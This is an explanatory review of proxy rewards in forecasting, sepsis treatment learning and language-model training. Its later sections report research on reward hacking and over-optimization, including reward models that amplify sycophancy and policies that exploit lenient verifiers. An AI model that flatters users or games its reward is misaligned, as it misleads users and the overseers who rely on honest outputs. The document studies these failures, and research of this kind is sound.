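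Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model then answered nearly every question, up from 79 percent. But Afifi and colleagues found that access to the market price mattered more than training. When given the price, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market.

These scores can't be ranked against one another because they come from different questions. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) decline to build a leaderboard across papers, partly because many papers don't fully describe the systems they tested. Each study still shows that models can learn from outcomes despite the noise. But none of the teams trained a second model on prices for comparison, so the studies don't show that outcomes are better than prices.

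### Reducing luck without a price

Developers can also reduce luck by choosing which questions to train on. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on shares' later returns, keeping only cases in which the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. This removes many cases of bad luck, but it can teach a model that evidence is more reliable than it is. On their main test questions, which they selected in the same way, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 out of 100, and a simple rule that extends recent price trends scored 42.0. On all 412 candidate questions from the latest period, the model scored 25.9 and the rule scored 28.3. A 30-billion-parameter model beat the rule on both sets.

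Another option is to reward good research instead of the outcome. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a second language model graded each stage of a forecaster's work on criteria such as whether its sources were reliable and whether its probabilities followed from the evidence. On 126 Polymarket questions, this training improved the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the human reference.

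Their proof that such grades reduce noise without changing the average update assumes that the grades are calibrated, meaning each equals the expected final reward given the work so far. A market price must be unbiased in the same way, but this is harder to check for a grade. Chai and colleagues also examined 150 forecasts by advanced models and found that those with flawed reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as the others. They take this to mean that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. It could also mean that the flaws they looked for don't matter much for accuracy.

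### Blending the price with the outcome

A blended target gives the price m some weight w and the outcome X the rest:

wm + (1 − w)X = X − w(X − m).

The right-hand side has the same form as the correction for luck in poker, but X − m averages zero only if the price is right. The blend therefore keeps a share w of the market's error, but it reduces the variance from the outcome to (1 − w)² of its original value.

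Halawi and colleagues' 2024 forecasting system used an early form of blending. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a forecast counted as correct if it was within 15 points of the market price, on the side of the actual outcome. At a price of 60 percent, forecasts from 60 to 75 percent were correct if the event happened, and forecasts from 45 to 60 percent were correct if it didn't. This prevents the model from learning to answer 0 or 100 percent, but the safest answer is the price itself, because it counts as correct either way.

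Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, used a more flexible blend to predict whether announced company takeovers would go through. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on past deals by giving it model answers to imitate. After an announcement, the target company's share price implies a probability that its shareholders will do well, either because the deal closes or because a higher bid arrives. If m₇ is that probability seven days after the forecast, the training target for a bad outcome was

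w(1 − m₇) + (1 − w)F,

where F is 1 if the deal failed without a higher bid and 0 otherwise. The weight w was 0.3 when the deal was announced and fell smoothly to zero as it approached its resolution. They chose a price from a week later because trading just after an announcement is often erratic.

Suppose the market gives a new deal a 20 percent chance of failing and the true chance is 30 percent. A target that puts a weight of 0.3 on the price and 0.7 on the outcome is 0.76 if the deal fails and 0.06 if it doesn't, which averages 0.27. This average is 3 percentage points too low, compared with 10 for the market price, and the target has about half the variance of the outcome. If the market is wrong by this amount on every such deal, a weight of 0.3 on the price is best when the model can learn from about 49 comparable deals. With fewer deals, the price should have more weight. It also makes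 sense to reduce the price's weight over time, because the outcome depends less on luck once most of the obstacles to a deal have been cleared.

On 404 later deals, the system had a Brier score of 0.151, while the market's implied probabilities scored 0.199 even after a statistical adjustment. This score differs from ordinary accuracy because it gives failed deals as a group the same weight as successful ones, although about 84 percent of deals go through. The correlation between the system's forecasts and the market's probabilities was only 0.36, so the system hadn't simply learned to copy the market.

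Jajal and colleagues also trained a version on outcomes alone and left everything else the same. It scored 0.181, so the blend accounted for 0.030 of the improvement. Better calibration contributed 0.042, but the blended version was slightly worse at telling risky deals from safe ones, which reduced the gain by 0.012. Jajal and colleagues didn't report a version trained on prices alone.

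## Predicted mortality as a reward for intensive-care treatment

A forecast usually doesn't affect the event it predicts, but a medical treatment affects both the patient and the blood pressure and laboratory readings that a model uses to estimate the patient's risk of dying. A system that learns how to treat patients from these estimates may therefore learn to improve the readings without improving the patient's chances of survival.

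Most of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). High doses of either can cause harm, and doctors disagree about how much to give and when.

### Learning from hospital records

A program can't safely experiment on patients, so it learns from past patients' records. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used the records of 17,898 patients, 2,315 of whom died. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour windows and described the patient in each window by 48 measurements. They classified the treatment in each window as one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The program uses these records to estimate the total future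 reward that would follow each combination and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

The simplest reward is survival. One of the best-known early systems, by Komorowski and colleagues (2018), received +100 if a patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, as Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Survival is the right thing to reward, but this method uses one outcome to grade as many as 18 decisions in a 72-hour record, and much of that outcome is due to luck. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, point out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment, while a very sick one may die despite the best treatment. If better doses lowered mortality from 30 to 28 percent, even a randomized experiment would need about 4,100 patients in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors.

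### Rewarding a lower organ-failure score

Raghu and colleagues therefore added rewards during the stay. They used the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 (healthy) to 4 and adds up the ratings, and the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. After each window, the reward is

−0.025 × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 tanh(change in lactate).

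The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2. At the end of the stay, the system also receives +15 if the patient survives or −15 if the patient dies. Raghu and colleagues chose the coefficients so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the final one.

The coefficients weight some changes oddly. If lactate is in the usual units, millimoles per liter, a rise of 1 lowers the reward by 1.52, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. The limit on large changes also means that a patient whose lactate rises sharply and then slowly recovers can gain reward overall. A rise of 4 in one window subtracts 2.00, but a fall of 1 in each of the next four windows adds 6.09. The patient's lactate ends where it began, yet the net gain is 4.09, about a seventh of the 30-point difference between survival and death.

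*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a language-model treatment system whose reward still uses the same formula and coefficients. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on a smoothed organ-failure score instead of survival.

### Rewarding a lower predicted risk

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a model's estimate of the risk itself. They trained a neural network to predict death from a patient's current measurements, then rewarded treatment for lowering the prediction. If f(o) is the predicted probability of death before a window and f(o′) the probability after it, the reward is

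log[f(o)/(1 − f(o))] − log[f(o′)/(1 − f(o′))].

The reward is the fall in the predicted log-odds of death. For example, a fall in predicted risk from 40 to 10 percent gives a reward of 1.79. The printed formula has an extra factor of f(o′), which is probably a misprint, since the text describes a plain change in log-odds.

Over a whole stay, almost everything in this reward cancels. If ℓₜ is the log-odds after t windows, the total over T windows is

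(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁) + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) + … + (ℓ_{T−1} − ℓ_T) = ℓ₀ − ℓ_T.

Treatment can't change the starting risk ℓ₀, so it affects the policy's reward only through the last predicted risk. Peng and colleagues added no reward for survival, because they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself. If a patient dies after a low last predicted risk, the policy therefore gets the same reward as if the patient had gone home.

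The cancellation is slightly incomplete because these systems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for every window of delay. Peng and colleagues used a γ of 0.99, so in an 18-window stay the last predicted risk has 84 percent of the weight and the intermediate risks share the other 16 percent.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) based the reward on both predicted risk of death and the real outcome. They predicted risk with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. When one patient died and another survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died about 85 percent of the time. Its four most important inputs were the Glasgow coma scale (a rating of consciousness), blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), bilirubin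 (which builds up when the liver fails) and lactate. The reward was the fall in the predicted probability of death after each window, plus 1 if the patient was discharged alive and minus 1 if the patient died.

The table compares the total undiscounted rewards for one patient. In a single window, the patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6, lactate from 4 to 2 and predicted risk from 40 to 10 percent. The patient then either goes home or dies.

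| Reward | Patient goes home | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Survival alone (Komorowski) | +100 | −100 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival (Raghu) | +17.2 | −12.8 |
| Predicted risk alone (Peng) | +1.79 | +1.79 |
| Predicted risk and survival (Liu) | +1.30 | −0.70 |

In Liu and colleagues' design, survival always earns more than death, but predicted risk still strongly affects the reward. A treatment that lowers the last predicted risk by ten percentage points without saving anyone earns as much as one that raises survival by five points. Adding the prediction to a reward for survival alone reduced the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 milliliters per window. The system also rejected doctors' choices less often, 64.0 percent of the time instead of 69.9. Liu and colleagues think this is because the reward resembles doctors' short-term goals, but closer agreement with doctors doesn't show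 that more patients would live.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Take any function Φ of the patient's state, which they call a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward whenever the state changes from s to s′. The best policy stays the same, whatever Φ is. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't control the starting state s₀, and if the potential is zero once the stay has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy. As in the luck correction for poker, a bad estimate may slow learning but doesn't change the right answer. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward is safe in every environment.

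A plain difference in potentials doesn't quite qualify, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

With a γ of 0.99, the system receives an extra 1 percent of the new potential at every step. If the potential is minus the log-odds of death, this adds a small reward for every window in which the predicted risk is low. That could lead it to favor a treatment that improves the readings early over one that saves slightly more patients.

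Riachi and colleagues note that neither the SOFA reward nor Peng and colleagues' reward has the safe form. Peng and colleagues' reward omits γ, but its larger problems are that it never cancels the credit for the last predicted risk and is not added to a reward for survival. If Peng and colleagues had corrected the form but still left out a survival reward, every policy would have earned the same total and the system would have had nothing to learn.

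Something similar affects the reward in *medR*. It uses the γ form, with a potential that measures how close the patient's readings are to normal, but it leaves out survival and subtracts a penalty for treatment. The potential shrinks over time, which Xu and colleagues say forces the system to stabilize patients early. But the potential terms still add up to the discounted final potential minus the initial one, so later terms cancel the reward for an early improvement. In a long stay, the final potential is close to zero and the total depends mostly on the treatment penalty, which favors giving less treatment. Xu and colleagues' system did recommend lower doses than systems with older rewards, which they count as an advantage.

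Predicted risk can also set the discount factor instead of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) gives a system a reward of 1 if the patient leaves intensive care alive and 0 otherwise, and uses the predicted chance of surviving each hour as the discount factor. The value of a treatment is then an estimated probability of survival, which doctors can interpret directly. Errors in the risk model still affect this estimate. If the true risk of death is 0.2 percent an hour and the model predicts 0.1 percent, the estimated chance of surviving 72 hours is 93 percent instead of 87 percent.

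### Patients who were already being treated

The records also make it hard to learn what a treatment does, even when the reward is survival itself. Doctors give the most treatment to the sickest patients, so treatment can appear to cause deaths. Suppose a program can't tell 100 mild cases from 100 severe ones. Treatment makes no difference to the mild cases but lowers mortality among the severe ones from 60 to 40 percent.

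| | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| All cases | 34 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The program has only the bottom row, so it estimates that treatment is harmful. Liu and colleagues found this bias in their own system. They reduced it by grouping patients by the measurements most closely related to outcomes and treatment, but some mixing remained.

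A risk model adds a further error because it learns how often patients with certain readings died under the care they received. Riachi and colleagues point out that the risk may be different under a new policy. Suppose doctors treat patients with a certain lactate level aggressively and 20 percent die, but 50 percent would die with weaker treatment. A policy that treats them less aggressively would still be graded as if their risk were 20 percent.

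Some errors in the risk model are harmless. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, although survivors outnumbered non-survivors seven to one. This should inflate the predicted odds of death about sevenfold, but it adds roughly the same constant to every log-odds, and the constant cancels because the reward is a difference between log-odds. Errors that depend on the treatment don't cancel. High accuracy doesn't rule them out, because a model can be good at identifying who will die without being good at identifying what would save them.

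### Better readings without better survival

Suppose 40 percent of patients with low blood pressure die, compared with 15 percent of those with normal blood pressure. A drug that restores normal pressure but doesn't affect the underlying illness would earn 1.33 under the log-odds reward without saving anyone.

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), Prentice set out criteria for accepting one. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must predict the true outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value do equally well. A mortality index that predicts well meets only the prediction requirement. Later statisticians have also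 asked whether, across many trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival.

Blood pressure was a misleading surrogate for survival in a trial of the drug 546C88 for septic shock, the severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure collapses. The drug blocks production of nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels, and had raised blood pressure in earlier tests. López and colleagues (2004) reported that 59 percent of the 439 patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49 percent of the 358 who received a placebo. The safety board had the trial stopped early.

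Vasopressors already in use show a milder version of the problem. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, concludes that patients who start these drugs early reach their blood pressure target and clear lactate sooner, but two large randomized trials found no improvement in survival. Doctors often add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the standard drug, which lowers the norepinephrine dose patients need. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that large trials confirmed this effect but found no reduction in overall mortality, although patients with less severe shock may have benefited.

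In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system to decide when to start vasopressin. Its reward combined death with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose, so it directly rewarded an effect that vasopressin is known to have whether or not it saves lives. The system recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of patients in three outside datasets, while doctors had given it to 31 percent.

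Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, report that the system lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. They warn that many small gains could outweigh a death. Discounting makes this easier because it shrinks the penalty for later deaths. With hourly steps and a γ of 0.99, a death at hour 120 counts for only about 6 points at the onset of shock, so seven early dose reductions could outweigh it.

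### A risk score with the wrong target

A model can also predict its target accurately when the target is a poor substitute for what matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it.

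The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking it against its own target would not have revealed a problem. At the score that led to automatic enrollment in the program, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When they worked with the manufacturer on a score that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 percent.

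A reward for treatment could go wrong in the same way if its risk model learned from costs or length of stay.

### What past records can settle

Before anyone tries a policy on patients, researchers use old records to estimate how well it would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors chose what the policy would have chosen. The weights multiply from window to window, so few patients end up with much weight. A policy that matches the doctors in 80 percent of windows would match them in all 18 for less than 2 percent of patients. Peng and colleagues had nearly 4,000 patients in their test set, but a few observations each had around a tenth of the total weight.

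Peng and colleagues reduced the noise with a correction like the one in poker, built from estimated values of the patient's states. But here the evaluator has to estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment, and the correction is unbiased only if those probabilities or the estimated values are accurate. They could not guarantee that either was accurate. Their best policy scored 5.03 or 5.72, depending on which estimated values they used, compared with 3.76 for the doctors.

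Off-policy evaluation also takes the reward as given. Xu and colleagues graded every policy on a reward written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. The doctors scored −54.5, a policy trained on survival alone scored −45.3, one trained on SOFA scored −13.1, and the researchers' own policy scored −12.4. They conclude that stabilizing patients is a more reliable training signal than survival. But these scores only measure how well each policy does on DeepSeek-R1's reward, so they don't show which policy would keep more patients alive.

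Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, avoided this circularity by judging policies against patients' actual outcomes. They trained policies on different rewards with the same algorithm, then tested whether patients did worse when their doctors' doses were further from a policy's advice. Each one-standard-deviation increase in that distance was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death, whether the policy was trained on survival alone, on survival with SOFA and lactate, or on a reward learned from discharge summaries. The extra rewards therefore brought no visible advantage in mortality, although the discharge-summary policy was more closely associated with faster recovery. Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations. Doctors give the highest doses to patients who are deteriorating,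 so a policy that favors low doses can look better than it is. The analysis adjusted for how sick patients were at the start, but not for how their condition changed later.

The vasopressin study has the same problem, even though it examined a single decision and graded the result on actual deaths. Patients whose treatment followed the system's rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain this entirely if it changed both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of 1.27 would be enough to make the result non-significant. The records lacked some possible confounders, such as the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it. The association was also no longer significant when every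 part of the reward had equal weight.

Off-policy evaluation can still help researchers discard policies that do poorly even on their own reward, and it is most reliable for policies close to what doctors already do. It can't show what would happen under treatments doctors rarely tried, or correct for factors nobody recorded. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes an ongoing trial of a closely related question in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin when a patient is on a low dose of other vasopressors and waiting until that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

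## Reward models as estimates of human preference

Much of what people ask of language models, such as a clear explanation or a tactful email, has no later outcome that shows whether the answer was good. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to these choices, and train the language model to increase the reward model's score. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of replacement because the score takes the place of a person's choice.

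### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, gives each answer a reward r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

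P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If 70 percent of raters would choose the first, the difference is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over the comparisons. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect.

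A single rater's choice is an unreliable guide to what most people prefer. In this example, three raters in ten would pick B, and a system that learned from one of them would wrongly learn to rank B first. The average choice of 100 raters would have a standard error of only 4.6 percentage points, but developers seldom collect 100 opinions on one pair of answers. The reward model instead pools choices across many pairs. Thousands of raters who each judged different answers might together show that people like direct replies. Pooling mostly cancels out slips, moods and individual tastes, but it also hides real disagreement, because the reward model ranks A first even if B serves 30 percent of people better.

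### Preferences that raters share

Pooling can't remove a preference that most raters share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They take pairs of answers, one agreeing with the mistake and one correcting it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

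Raters can prefer agreement most of the time without producing this bias. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 percent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent in the tenth, where the mistake is obvious. The average log-odds is then −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's false suggestion or an unjustified challenge to a first answer. For each prompt, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The team then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, the chosen answer was more often sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored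 agreement, and less often sycophantic on the others. A language model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports biases related to length, confidence and agreement in five reward models, most of them close to the best available. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

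The results for length were more mixed. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers (184 words on average) with correct answers (171 words) and padded correct answers (477 words). The oldest reward model did no better than chance at choosing the ordinary correct answers over the wrong ones, but it usually chose the padded correct answers. Several newer models penalized padding, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

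A bias in a reward model doesn't always affect the policy trained with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with one of these five reward models. The training didn't noticeably change the language model's stated confidence or factual accuracy. The bias against hedging affected the policy only after the researchers changed the reward, as described below.

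### Why selection magnifies errors

A reward model's errors look smaller on a fixed test than in use, because optimization favors answers the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of a language model's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. On random pairs of answers, the reward model picks the better one 85 percent of the time, and its average error is zero.

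Suppose the reward model now picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers. The scores have a variance of 1.25, so their standard deviation is 1.118. The highest of 100 normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.80. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the variance in scores, so on average 2.24 points of the winner's score come from quality and 0.56 from error. The error averages zero over all 100 answers, but the winner's error tends to be positive because a positive error makes an answer more likely to be picked.

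The selection is still worthwhile, since a perfect judge would have gained only 2.51. With normal errors, four fifths of any increase in the score is real, however many answers there are. But heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, can reverse the benefit. Suppose one answer in 1,000 also contains something that the reward model overrates by 10 points.

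| Answers to choose from | True quality of the winner, normal errors only | True quality of the winner, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.22 |

A test on 1,000 random pairs would contain about two of these overrated answers, which would barely affect the result. But among 1,000 candidate answers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is overrated, and an overrated answer then scores highest almost regardless of its quality. If the errors follow a power law, and so have no upper limit, the true quality of the highest-scoring answer falls back towards the average as the number of answers grows. Quality alone would produce a score of 10 about once in 10²³ answers, so almost every answer with such a score has it because of a huge error.

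Shapira and colleagues argue that stronger optimization during training gives more weight to the highest rewards. A few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can therefore make a policy more sycophantic, even if the reward model favors corrections on average.

### Over-optimization

The best-known measurements of this problem are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, fitted smaller reward models to its choices, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the score from the large model, which counted as the truth, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, they described the true gain by the curve

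d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new answer probabilities are from those of the starting model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). In the example with only normal errors, the gain is roughly proportional to d and has no peak, so a clearly positive β indicates more damaging errors.

To limit over-optimization, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from the starting model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to explain why the true reward falls. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score, then rescales the probabilities so that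 they add up to 1. If the reward model overrates an answer by ε, the answer's weight before rescaling is too large by a factor of e^(ε/λ), which grows exponentially with ε and with 1/λ.

Suppose a model starts out giving a correct answer, worth 1, 90% of the time and a flattering wrong answer, worth 0, 10% of the time. The reward model scores the flattering answer at 1.5.

| Penalty λ | Flattering answers with true rewards | Flattering answers with the reward model |
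|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 58% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 94% |

The same error of 1.5 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 4.5 when λ is 1 and by 3.3 million when λ is 0.1.

Errors unrelated to quality are less dangerous. According to the same formula, they don't reduce the policy's true reward at a given λ, but the policy has to move further from the starting model for the same gain. This result fails if the errors have heavy enough tails, because the average of e^(ε/λ) is then infinite. The theory also assumes that training finds the best possible policy. In the team's experiments, best-of-N selection came close to that limit, but the usual training methods fell well short of it.

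The theory treats the error in each answer's score as fixed and doesn't explain why the errors on new answers might be large. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that as a policy learns, its answers become less and less like those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### When random mistakes are tolerable

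A policy can gain much less from a reward's mistakes when they follow no pattern. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 small programming problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, inverted every test result for the whole group of answers, so that correct programs failed and wrong ones passed.

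Without errors, the trained model had an average validation score of 0.890. At error rates up to 20 percent, the score stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30 percent it was two points lower. At 40 percent and above, it fell substantially. There were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, so the loss at 20 percent could be as large as about three points.

The training method was GRPO, which compares the answers within a group. Inverting a whole group's results reverses each answer's advantage A, so the average advantage is

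(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

An error rate of 20 percent leaves 60 percent of the signal, still pointing in the right direction, and an error rate of 50 percent leaves none.

Mistakes within a group seem to do more harm than inverting the whole group, because they can change the order of the answers without fully reversing it. At an error rate of 10 percent, the best score was 0.89 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups, 0.86 when they inverted each answer's results separately, and 0.85 when they inverted individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

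The claim in the paper's title doesn't hold for every verifier. When a 30-billion-parameter language model replaced the tests as the judge of the programs, the policy's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's grades rose. This looks like over-optimization, although there was only one run per judge. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the random errors in their experiments don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

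Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted answers close to the right number. After about 50 training steps, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all answers then received the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving. In another comparison, accuracy collapsed when the verifier accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, but merely stopped improving when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier had the lower error rate.

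### Rewards from the policy's own answers

Some researchers have tried rewards that need no outside judgments. With a majority-vote reward, the policy answers a question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. With a self-certainty reward, the policy gets a higher reward when it is more confident in its own output.

Majority voting removes the random variation in single answers, much as pooling does for raters, but the reference estimate now contains the policy's own errors. If a policy gives one answer to a question 60 percent of the time, majority voting will usually reward that answer and make it more common, even if it is wrong. The policy can also earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Rewarding self-certainty is worse still, because that reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

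*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards in mathematics, science and problems about graphs. Training with self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in models already trained heavily on mathematics. A general-purpose model improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. The mathematical models probably did better because their most common answer was right often enough. Consistent with this, a small Llama model that had failed with majority voting improved after extra training on mathematical text and worked solutions.

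Wrong answer keys harmed the same models much less. Rahman and colleagues replaced the right answer to some questions with the policy's most common wrong answer. With up to 30 percent of questions changed, most models did about as well as with correct keys, and the Qwen models tolerated 70 percent in mathematics and science. These errors were systematic for each question, but probably no simple rule would have let a policy predict them on new questions. Llama models could still memorize them, fitting the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones, and did worse on new problems once half the keys were wrong.

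### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training. In their simplest model, the log-probability of an answer, up to a constant that is the same for all answers, changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. Common answers with above-average rewards therefore gain ground fastest.

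Under this formula, giving a bad answer the highest reward is harmful in a familiar way, because the policy learns to give that answer. Giving a middling reward to a bad but common answer can also be harmful, because the policy may get stuck on it. If a bad answer's reward is wrong but still below average, the error is usually harmless, since training makes the answer less likely anyway. Errors about very rare answers are also harmless, at least for a while.

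An error in the reward model helps if it keeps the policy away from a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20 percent, and all others are worth −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's probability initially grows about 18 times as fast as the best one's, because the mediocre answer is 20 times as common and its advantage is nearly as large. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the best answer has an advantage of only 0.2 and rarely appears, so progress nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one.

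Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. But this didn't always happen, and partial credit sometimes worked better.

The theorem behind the claim about rare answers covers only a fixed amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer an answer has to be for errors about it to remain harmless. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which an initially rare pattern took over.

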